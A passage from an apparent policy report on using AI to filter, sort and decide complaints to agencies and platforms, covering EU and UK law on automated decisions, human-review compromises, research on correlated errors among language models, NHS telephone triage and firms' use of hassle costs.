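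People without a lawyer may have the most to gain. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) reports that consumer complaints in India often fail because people send them to the wrong body or miss a legal requirement. The paper describes a chatbot designed to prevent such mistakes, which explains the law, helps to write the complaint and guides the person through any further steps. A similar tool might tell Joan to ask which records the agency had used, and the answer could lead her to the council's address register.

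The evidence that such help improves complaints is mixed. In a related task, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts, choose the relevant law and explain their choice. Some had no help, some saw one AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws. The single suggestion saved time when it was correct, but it did not improve people's own explanations and sometimes made them worse. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who had seen a single suggestion. Schmitz and colleagues also found no evidence that claimants in the German social courts had become more likely to win.

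These benefits do not require a complaint filter, since an agency can welcome complaints written with AI and still have people read them. They support automation indirectly, because the agency will have more people to answer if AI helps more of them state a valid complaint.

### Whether automation would clear the queue

Operators' claims about time saved are mostly forecasts. England's education department, for example, expects its drafting tool to save time, and Wiltshire Council is still only considering AI summaries and draft replies. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges and found that governments had introduced AI tools in response to 21 of them. Nearly all of these tools handled a single step, and Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether they worked. They think AI could greatly increase the number of cases an office handles, but they found no precedent for handing most of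 the process to AI.

Faster answers might also attract more complaints. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that led to a 33% increase in reports. Some of the extra complaints would come from people with a valid case whom the old process had discouraged. Defenders of automation would count that as a success, even if the queue did not get shorter.

Two of the offices that describe the flood of complaints most vividly do not want to automate their own decisions. The Financial Ombudsman Service uses AI to help its investigators but says AI will never replace their judgement, and South Africa's ombudsman makes sure people write its responses. Some defenders of automation reply that people could supervise the system as a whole instead of deciding every complaint.

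## The case for letting machines sort and people decide

Many ombudsmen and lawmakers have compromised by letting software sort complaints but requiring people to decide them. Supporters of this approach accept that staff cannot keep up with the reading without help. They also expect a sorting mistake to do less damage than a wrong decision, because staff can redirect a missorted complaint, whereas a refusal ends the case unless the complainant takes it further.

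### What ombudsmen promise

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI to summarise incoming complaints for triage, but forbids its officers to use AI for any decision under its legislation. Officers also may not send out AI-generated text, so they write every reply to complainants themselves. Each new use of AI needs its own approval after an impact assessment, and the office's executives consider any high-risk uses. The office reports no current high-risk uses, so it evidently regards the summaries as a low or medium risk.

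England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman gave a similar assurance when it launched its chatbot. "Every decision we make will continue to be made by a real person," said the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, in the office's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* (2026). A committee that includes an independent expert oversees how the office uses AI.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, is testing AI to make its work more efficient. But its lead insurance ombudsman, Emma Curtis, told a forum, "We will never use AI to make decisions," according to Insurance News' *Ombudsman 'will never use AI' for dispute rulings*. Her colleague Chris Liamos said AI-written documents can look compelling until someone checks them and finds the mistakes. He was talking about documents that parties to a dispute send in, so his experience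 is weaker evidence about a tool the authority had chosen and tested itself.

These promises don't cover the many tasks that fall between sorting and deciding. The English office, for example, is looking at AI for "administrative tasks" in its investigations. That could mean booking a phone call or choosing which 20 pages of a 200-page complaint the investigator sees first.

### What the law requires

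Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that holds whether or not anyone objects. The ban has exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that another law authorises with suitable safeguards.

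Whether involving a person keeps an organisation outside Article 22 depends on what that person has to do. Under EU guidance from 2018, the person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes national regulators, took a stricter line in draft guidance on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), removing a post can count as solely automated even if a person approves it, if that person "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. That test could be read either way for a reviewer who studies a case carefully and then agrees with the software.

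Uber lost a Dutch case over this kind of review. The company used software to detect possible fraud by drivers, and closed an account only after two members of its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. A court in Amsterdam accepted that as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding in April 2023 because, on the facts, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports. It therefore treated the closures as solely automated, and also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrecy entitled the company to withhold how its fraud detection worked.

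According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, two people had agreed on each closure, but Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. A driver with an innocent explanation for an odd journey had no chance to give it to the people deciding. The drivers won their case but did not get a quick remedy. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October the court found Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

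Britain has relaxed the ban but kept the idea of human involvement. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. A minister can specify what counts as meaningful involvement, with Parliament's approval.

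Human review therefore serves two purposes in British law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the protections people receive if the decision is. So if a clerk at Joan Pryce's benefits agency had properly examined the address mismatch before stopping her money, the decision would not have been solely automated, and the Act would not have entitled Joan to human intervention when she complained. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that other rules often require public bodies to provide human review anyway. If software alone then rejected her complaint, Joan could also argue that the rejection was a new, solely automated decision with a significant effect on her.

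The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. There are about 43 million of them in the EU, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). It gives them the right to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The directive goes further than Article 22 by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

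Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In the other member states, a courier who loses an account must for now rely mainly on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did.

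Of these laws, the DSA deals most directly with complaints. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post or the closure of an account. Paragraph 5, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the platform to send the complainant a "reasoned decision". Paragraph 6 requires suitably qualified people to supervise these decisions, and does not allow platforms to leave them "solely" to automated tools. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024, but lawyers disagree about whether a person must look at every complaint.

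### Reviewing the system or each complaint

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that paragraph 6 does not require people to review each complaint. They point out that a supervisor can oversee work without doing all of it. They also rely on Recital 58, part of the DSA's introductory text, which describes complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, the phrase applies to the systems, so they conclude that people must review the system as a whole.

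Griffin and Stallman think this is the better policy as well as a permissible reading of the law. The law might require a person in an automated process to correct errors, give reasons, respect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, help users deal with the system, or preserve jobs. They consider error correction and clear explanations the most relevant aims for moderation. They doubt that having a badly paid worker on another continent glance at someone's post serves that person's dignity. Such workers already face demanding quotas and tend to defer to the software, so sending them more complaints would probably produce more rubber-stamping.

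Instead, Griffin and Stallman would have a smaller, better-paid group of experts examine representative samples of decisions in depth. These experts would need to see what had triggered the software, and their corrections would help improve it. If the software had confused news reports about terrorism with terrorist recruitment, for example, they could identify the features that distinguish the two.

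Their argument about scale is less decisive than it looks. They cite figures showing that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users contested 1% of those removals, there would be 11.6 million complaints. Handling them would take about 2,000 full-time reviewers at five minutes per complaint, or about 400 at one minute. Either number would be expensive for comments on a single platform, but both are well below the 15,000 moderators that Griffin and Stallman report for Facebook. The main difficulty is review quality, since a reviewer can do little more than glance at a complaint in one minute.

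Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose all access to a platform. These users should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and have a real exchange with them, except perhaps in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. If a trained model caused the mistake, the reviewer should also make sure the model learns from it. The principle is that the more a person stands to lose, the more thorough the review should be. The exception would surely cover Joan, who has lost her income. If it were applied to benefits, bank accounts and insurance claims, it could cover most of the complaints that matter.

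The wording of the DSA counts against Griffin and Stallman's reading. Paragraph 6 applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 is about the answer to an individual complaint. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Griffin and Stallman can still argue that general supervision extends to every decision made under it, but it is harder to explain how an answer that software produced without any human involvement is not "solely" automated. The EDPB welcomes paragraph 6 in its draft guidelines but repeats the wording without settling the question.

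Sampling also does little for the people outside the sample. Suppose a filter rejects 10,000 complaints, and 300 of them are valid complaints with the same cause. A random sample of 500 would contain about 15 of the 300, which may be enough for an expert to notice the pattern. The platform could then repair the filter, but the other roughly 285 people would remain without a remedy unless it reopened their cases. A duty to search for similar cases would answer much of this objection, but the platform would still choose the experts and decide what to do with their findings.

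### When sorting settles the case

The compromise depends on a clear line between sorting a complaint and deciding it. The Court of Justice considered a similar line in December 2023, in the judgment from which the EDPB took the phrase "draws strongly". A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, and not just preparation for the lender's decision, if the lender drew strongly on it. On a narrower reading, organisations could avoid Article 22 by having a machine prepare a decision and a person formally make it.

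The same reasoning could apply to a summary. If an officer reads only "Customer disputes suspension following change of address" and upholds the suspension, everything the officer knows about Joan's complaint came from the software. Joan could argue that the decision was automated in substance, but she would need evidence of how the officer reached it, and an ordinary case file may not show whether anybody opened her letter. The agency could record this automatically, which would make her argument much easier to test.

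A wrong label is harder to challenge because there may be no decision on the complaint. If a clerk closes Joan's letter as a change of address, the agency never records it as a complaint, so a rule about who must decide complaints has no effect. Joan could argue that the label was itself a decision with a significant effect, but she is unlikely to know the label exists.

British law offers a partial remedy. Since June 2026, organisations have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days, according to National Law Review. If Joan complains that the agency holds inaccurate data about her, she should at least receive a dated acknowledgement. But the agency must first recognise her letter as a data protection complaint, and it may rely on the same software to do so.

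A low place in the queue can amount to a refusal. Suppose an office receives 100 complaints a day, its staff can handle 80, and software marks 80 of them as priorities. If staff always take the priority cases first, they never reach the other 20, although nobody has decided to reject them.

Regulators have begun to consider whether sorting can be a decision. In its final *Guidelines 3/2025* (2026), the EDPB accepts that a platform's choice of which posts to show a user may count as a decision under Article 22, notably if it can have serious consequences. The guidelines concern social media feeds, and applying them to a complaints queue would be a further step. According to an EDPB consultation report (2026), even applying Article 22 to feeds raised concerns, and the board added a footnote to answer criticism of its broad reading.

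On work apps, a ranking can do harm without any visible refusal. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Search rankings and ratings influence who receives offers, but a low-ranked worker gets no notice to contest. Someone whose complaint stays near the bottom of a queue is in much the same position.

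Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells online services to look for solely automated decisions at every stage of moderation. Its guidance, *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, describes the law before the 2025 Act. It says a tool that removes links on a list compiled by people is not necessarily making a decision, because people have already decided what belongs on the list. A classifier that predicts whether a post breaks the rules is more likely to be making one. If the same distinction applied to complaints, a fixed rule that closed every complaint after a deadline might fall outside the safeguards for solely automated decisions, even though it would end cases just as a classifier would.

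Labels can also affect later complaints. Article 23 of the DSA allows a platform to stop processing complaints from someone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. If a filter wrongly applied that label to several valid complaints, the person who submitted them could lose access to the complaint system. The platform must first give a warning and consider each case individually. The EDPB stresses that the data behind such a suspension should be accurate.

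These rules on decisions do not help someone who gives up before complaining. Article 12 of the DSA partly fills this gap by requiring online services to offer users a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools", according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, so a platform cannot make a chatbot its only point of contact. The British Act's provisions on automated decisions contain no equivalent rule, although an agency whose chatbot never transferred anyone to a person would struggle to show that people could obtain human intervention.

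### Making the compromise stricter

Defenders of the compromise can accept most of these criticisms and add safeguards. Software could change the order in which staff read complaints without removing any, as with the urgent-message flags at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. A maximum waiting time would stop low-ranked complaints from waiting indefinitely. The agency could also show people the label on their complaint and ask whether it was right, which would let Joan reply that she had never moved. An officer with the power to change the decision would read the original complaint as well as the summary before any complaint was closed.

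These conditions use up much of the time that automation was meant to save. Suppose a complaint takes 70 minutes of staff time, with 10 spent on sorting and 60 on reading, investigating and deciding. If software did all the sorting, an office that now closes 8,000 complaints a month could close about 9,300. If 10,000 arrived each month, the backlog would still grow by nearly 700 a month. To stop that growth, the office would have to hire more people or spend less time on each case. Officers with less time would probably rely more on the summaries. Research on how far people defer to software is relevant to how much the officers' decisions would then add.

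## Whether the filter repeats the errors of the decisions complained about

Officers can correct a mistaken decision only if the complaint about it reaches them, so the safety of a filter depends on which valid complaints it rejects. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 complaints, 4,000 of them valid, and its filter sends officers 90% of the valid complaints and rejects 80% of the unfounded ones. The filter then rejects 4,800 unfounded complaints and 400 valid ones, so about 8% of the rejected complaints are valid.

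Now suppose that 1,500 of the valid complaints come from people in renumbered flats, like Joan Pryce. The filter, like the benefits software, tends to mistake a new address for a move, and it rejects half of these complaints (750), along with 250 of the other 2,500 valid ones. It now rejects 5,800 complaints in total, of which 1,000 (17%) are valid, and three quarters of those valid complaints come from people in renumbered flats.

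### Why average accuracy hides a blind spot

The agency may not notice, because its main performance figure is overall accuracy, the share of complaints that the filter sorts correctly, and this falls only from 84% to 78%. The agency could even bring accuracy back to 84% without helping any of the 1,000 people, by making the filter reject 90% of unfounded complaints instead of 80%.

| | No blind spot | Blind spot | Blind spot, more unfounded complaints rejected |
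|---|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints rejected | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unfounded complaints rejected | 4,800 | 4,800 | 5,400 |
| Valid share of all rejections | 8% | 17% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 78% | 84% |

Sensitivity is more informative, since it falls from 90% to 75%. But the 75% figure averages 90% for most people and 50% for those in the blind spot. An agency can report the two groups separately only if it already knows that the blind spot exists.

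The test used to evaluate the filter may repeat the same error. Suppose staff prepare the test by checking old complaints against the agency's own address records. They wrongly mark all 1,500 complaints about renumbered flats as unfounded, so each one that the filter passes on counts as a mistake. The filter that passes on half of them scores 78% on this test, while a filter that rejected all 1,500 would score 86%. In reality, the filter that rejected them all would be right about only 71% of complaints and would reject 1,750 valid ones. To find these wrongly rejected complaints, somebody has to check a sample of rejections against evidence from outside the system.

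### How often two systems err together

The number of valid complaints that a filter loses depends on how often it errs and on how far its errors coincide with those of the decision system. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship for two models that judge the same false claim, such as "Joan has moved". If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, the share that both accept is

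p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are unrelated, and it rises as they coincide more often.

Suppose 1,000 claimants have not moved, but the benefits software wrongly decides that 100 of them have. The filter, if given all 1,000 files, would wrongly decide that 50 had moved. If all 100 misjudged claimants complain and the two systems' errors are unrelated, the filter rejects 5 of the valid complaints. If all of the filter's errors are also errors of the software, it rejects 50. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors. With that correlation, the filter would reject about 21 of the 100 complaints, about four times as many as with unrelated errors.

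*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, mostly with ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate model may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with other accurate models.

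Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About one in five applicants got no interviews when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if employers had picked applicants at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, found that the models resembled one another but rarely all excluded the same person.

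A complaint filter does not answer a fresh question, however. It has to judge an answer that another system has already given. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this by having nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. They also measured how similar the models were, after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will still agree on at least 81% of questions.)

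After adjusting for the accuracy of the models being marked, Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges still gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as right, compared with 67% for a rival company's model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the rival was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small model's 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. These correlations do not establish a cause, and they come from exam questions, which are tidier than complaints.

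*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of a filter reviewing another program's decisions. It compared two classifiers with language models that reason before they answer. All of them judged the same 5,003 items, which people had already rated. One kind of item asked whether a student's chemistry answer made a required point. Of the errors each classifier was most confident about, the language models repeated 96.0% for one classifier and 86.5% for the other. They would have repeated about half if the errors had been unrelated.

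A common way to save money is to have a cheap program decide the cases it is sure of and send the rest to a better one. The cheap program's confident errors never reach the better program, which would probably have repeated them anyway. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, such arrangements beat the best single AI judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of the "errors" may be disagreements about the standard, because most of the AI judges were stricter than the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions. Clerks in benefit offices also follow such conventions, for example that renumbering does not count as a move.

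Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. If n models have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

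Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same pattern in maths, where answers are less open to dispute. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted about 2.3%. An agency that tested its systems two at a time could therefore underestimate how many complaints all of them would miss, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

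People's errors may overlap less than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But forecasters usually work separately, while clerks in one office share their training, manager and address records, so clerks' errors probably overlap more than forecasters' do.

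Some of the overlap between models may arise only because some questions are hard for all of them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. However, their method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model shares a flaw, the questions that expose it will be counted as hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no overlap among OpenAI's models alone, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

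The filter rejects Joan's complaint whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the remedy. A human reader may catch the mistake if the models have all learned to make the same error, but not if the file lacks the fact that would reveal it.

### Errors copied from past decisions

A filter can also pick up mistakes from the agency's records, whichever model it uses. Many AI systems look up similar past cases before they decide a new one. If the agency has already refused complaints from Joan's neighbours, a filter that retrieves those cases will find several apparent precedents for refusing hers.

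*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether past decisions affect how models decide refund, warranty and claim requests. Each model received the written rules, a request, and three near-identical past cases with their recorded decisions. Changing only those recorded decisions from refusal to approval made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approve 39 percentage points more requests.

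In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The model refused the refund all six times when the past cases were marked as refused, and approved it all six times when the same cases were marked as approved. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the overall effect to 22 points.

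Three of the six Claude and GPT models in the study also followed the recorded decisions, by 11 to 28 points. Yao and colleagues did not detect this effect in either company's largest model (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol), so an agency could avoid much of this problem by paying for a better model. The study used requests that DeepSeek had decided both ways, so the results are weak evidence about clear-cut cases.

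Even the largest models responded to the facts of past cases, though in the opposite direction. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests alongside strong past claims than alongside weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. A guest who had ten minutes of hot water seems to have a weak complaint when compared with guests who had no water at all. Joan's letter might also seem weaker if the filter compared it with letters from people who had already lost their homes.

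### A trial on sellers' appeals

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) tests an AI system on real appeals from sellers whom a large e-commerce platform had penalised. There, a second, more expert reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. The system is meant to reach the same decision as the second reviewer.

To build the system, Du and colleagues had a language model extract from old cases the evidence, the checks each reviewer made, and the conclusions they drew. For a new appeal, the system retrieves 20 similar cases and narrows them to the five most relevant. It identifies the checks that led the second reviewer to overturn the rejection in those cases, then searches the new file for evidence that would support the same checks. If vital information is missing, the system requests it instead of deciding.

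The second reviewer had overturned the original decision in 19 of the 27 test appeals. A language model working alone matched the reviewer 70.8% of the time, hardly better than approving every appeal, which would have matched 70% of the time. Giving the model past cases as plain text lowered its score to 63.0%. Letting it ask for more information, without past cases, raised the score to 87.5%, and the full system reached 95.8%.

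Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counted a request for information as correct if the reviewer had relied on evidence that was not in the file. The sample is also tiny. Scores of 70.8%, 87.5% and 95.8% are possible with 24 appeals but not with 27, so the versions may not all have been tested on the same cases.

Results from live use are more impressive. In its first 136 appeals, from January 2026, the system agreed with the second reviewer 132 times, or 97.1% (the abstract gives 96.3%). It approved none of the appeals that the reviewer rejected and 47 of the 48 that the reviewer approved, a sensitivity of 98%, well above the 90% in the worked example. But human reviewers had made the first rejections, so the trial can't show whether an AI filter repeats an AI system's errors. The trial also treated the second reviewer's decision as correct, so any mistake that the reviewer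 and the system both made counted as a success.

The trial also shows how much work a valid appeal can take. Appeals that overturned a decision involved an average of 4.9 checks, such as comparing an invoice with a supplier registry, while the others involved 2.0. In one case, about a customer who had received food three months past its date, the seller won after three rounds of appeal over 107 days, using purchase records, a warehouse inspection and confirmation from the supplier. According to Du and colleagues, second reviewers often overturned rejections because they had made checks that the first reviewer had skipped, rather than because they reasoned better from the same file. If valid benefit complaints are similar, a filter that favours cases staff can close quickly would tend to hold back the complaints most likely to succeed.

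### What telephone triage shows about missed cases

Telephone health lines also sort people before an expert sees them, and hospital records later show who was seriously ill. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, matched these records to 98,946 calls made to England's NHS 111 line. A call handler without medical training first follows a software script. The service then passes about half of all callers to a clinician, usually a nurse, who calls them back and uses different software. The study covers callers who went through both stages in 2019 and 2020.

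Of the callers whom a hospital admitted within a day, the script had rated 94.1% as needing care within six hours, so it missed about 6%. The clinicians missed about 18%. Of the callers whom an emergency department classed as very urgent or in need of resuscitation, the clinicians had rated 16.4% as non-urgent, and the script about 5%. The script achieved this by raising more false alarms. Hospitals admitted 9.2% of the callers whom it rated as needing care within two hours, compared with 18.0% for the clinicians. Admission is an imperfect measure of urgency, because some people get worse after they call and most of those admitted went home within a day.

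A second check can therefore miss people the first one caught. At least one in eight of the callers later admitted to hospital had an urgent rating from the script and a lower one from the clinician. An agency that runs complaints through several filters in a row faces the same risk, even if each filter looks accurate on its own.

These figures leave out callers whom the script told to look after themselves, who are the nearest equivalent of people with rejected complaints. An earlier study by Lewis and colleagues, cited by Sexton and colleagues, found that 11% of these callers went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and that hospitals admitted 37% of those who went. So hospitals admitted about 4% of the callers told to look after themselves.

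Researchers can also test triage with people who pose as patients and describe a prepared case. The 2008 Dutch study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* did this at 17 out-of-hours centres, none of which spotted the false patients. Staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls, overestimated it in 1%, and reached the right outcome in 58%. They also asked few of the questions that the agreed standard required, so some of the right outcomes may have been luck. The cases were of moderate or low urgency, and staff are known to do better with emergencies, so the 41% figure does not apply to cases such as heart attacks.

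The English and Dutch figures do not combine into one error rate because they come from different services and kinds of case. In their overview of systematic reviews, *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017) described the research as so diffuse that consistent lessons were hard to identify.

Sorting by topic goes wrong too. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues, 2021) reports that a trial run on the health line put 30% of calls in a category for unclear problems. Only 11.9% of all calls really involved an unclear problem, so at least three in five of the calls in that category belonged elsewhere. In a complaints office, "General enquiry" could become the same kind of catch-all, and a letter about door numbers would probably end up there.

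### Whether a different model or new evidence helps

An agency might respond by buying its filter from a different company than its decision system. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some support for this. It tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model being better at finding errors, not from the difference between the two models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

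Other studies also suggest that using a different model reduces the overlap in errors without removing it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on numerical estimates and found that errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. Even at 0.6, thirty answers carry less information than two independent ones.

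Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. They measured errors from the models' internal activity instead of their answers. In the example of the 1,000 claimants, the filter would then reject about 22 of every hundred valid complaints instead of about 29.

In one study, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families. When they came from the same family, the figure was 9.8% by one method of measurement and 8.4% by another, so it was not clear that mixing families helped. The accuracy of each model mattered more. An agency that chose a less accurate filter for the sake of variety could easily lose more valid complaints than before.

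Gorbett and colleagues also describe a simple check that can reveal some shared errors. The agency asks both systems whether Joan has moved and, separately, whether she has stayed where she was. If both systems answer yes to both questions, the agency can tell that they share at least one error without knowing whether she moved. The check misses the more worrying case, in which both systems consistently but wrongly answer that she moved.

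New evidence from the complainant is a more promising remedy, because it can supply a fact the decision system never had. Suppose half of the 1,500 people in the blind spot send a letter from the council about the new flat numbers, and the filter passes on 90% of their complaints. It would then reject 75 complaints from these 750 people and 375 from the 750 who sent nothing. It would also reject 250 valid complaints for other reasons, so the total number of valid complaints rejected would fall from 1,000 to 700.

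The sellers' appeals support this remedy, since extra checks often changed the outcome and the model did better when it could ask for missing information. But Joan can send the council's letter only if she knows that the address register caused the problem, and her notice did not mention it. The filter also has to give the letter more weight than the agency's own record, and several of the models in Yao and colleagues' study followed that kind of record too readily. Joan would have a better chance if someone thought to have the filter ask, "Has your address changed without you moving?"

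None of these studies tested whether a complainant's evidence stops an AI filter from repeating the error of an AI decision system. An agency could test this on complaints it has already upheld. It would run each one through the filter with and without the supporting document, and compare how many the filter passed on each time.

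## Whether automated handling makes people with valid complaints give up

Testing a filter on upheld complaints leaves out everyone who never managed to lodge a complaint. Some people give up at each step between a decision and a complaint, such as a login page, a menu with no suitable option, a chatbot that repeats itself or an hour on hold. Suppose 1,000 people with valid complaints must complete five such steps, and one in ten of those who reach each step gives up there. Only about 590 complaints arrive. Nobody refused the other 410 people, and the agency's records show only that their contacts ended.

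This quiet deflection can harm people with valid complaints, because a step that takes time or patience doesn't test whether a complaint is right. Joan Pryce, the school cook with the renumbered flat, might hang up after 40 minutes on hold because lunch service was starting.

### Why a firm might want a weak first tier

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how a firm can profit from such steps. In the model, customer service has two levels. Staff on the first level, such as call-centre operators, can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to take the claim to a manager, which means extra time and frustration. The model treats these as a "hassle cost". A customer will go on only if the extra money is worth more than the extra hassle.

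An invented example shows how this saves money. A firm owes 1,000 customers £100 each, and their hassle costs are spread evenly between nothing and £100. If the first operator could pay in full, the firm would pay out £100,000. If the operator can offer only £50, the 500 customers with hassle costs below £50 go to the manager and get their £100, while the other 500 settle for half, so the firm pays £75,000. Those who settled had the same claim as the rest and differed only in finding a second call more trouble. An offer of £20 would save less, because 800 customers would go to the manager.

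The firm need not intend to cheat anyone. In an early version of the work, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, Dukes (2016) looked for the complaint-handling structure that paid out least while still honouring legitimate complaints, and found that it had several tiers. According to a summary by the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, more hassle makes customers less likely to pursue minor claims and also helps the firm limit illegitimate ones.

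*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about Dukes and Zhu's research, describes a call centre whose agents could only replace an item or report on the progress of an order. They told anyone who insisted on a refund to ring the American headquarters during business hours. The research explains why a firment might gain from giving its first tier of agents so little power, but it did not measure how common such arrangements are or show how many firms use them for that reason. Zhu told the Star Tribune in *'Your call is important to us'* that the pair had relied on anecdotes and published reports.

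The model fits a benefits agency less well, since the agency has no profit to maximise and someone who has lost her income has a strong reason to persist. But an agency under pressure to cut its budget or backlog also gains when people give up. Software may make it more tempting to wear people down, because a chatbot can ask another question for almost nothing, while human operators must be paid for every minute they spend with a caller.

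### Experiments with a chatbot in front

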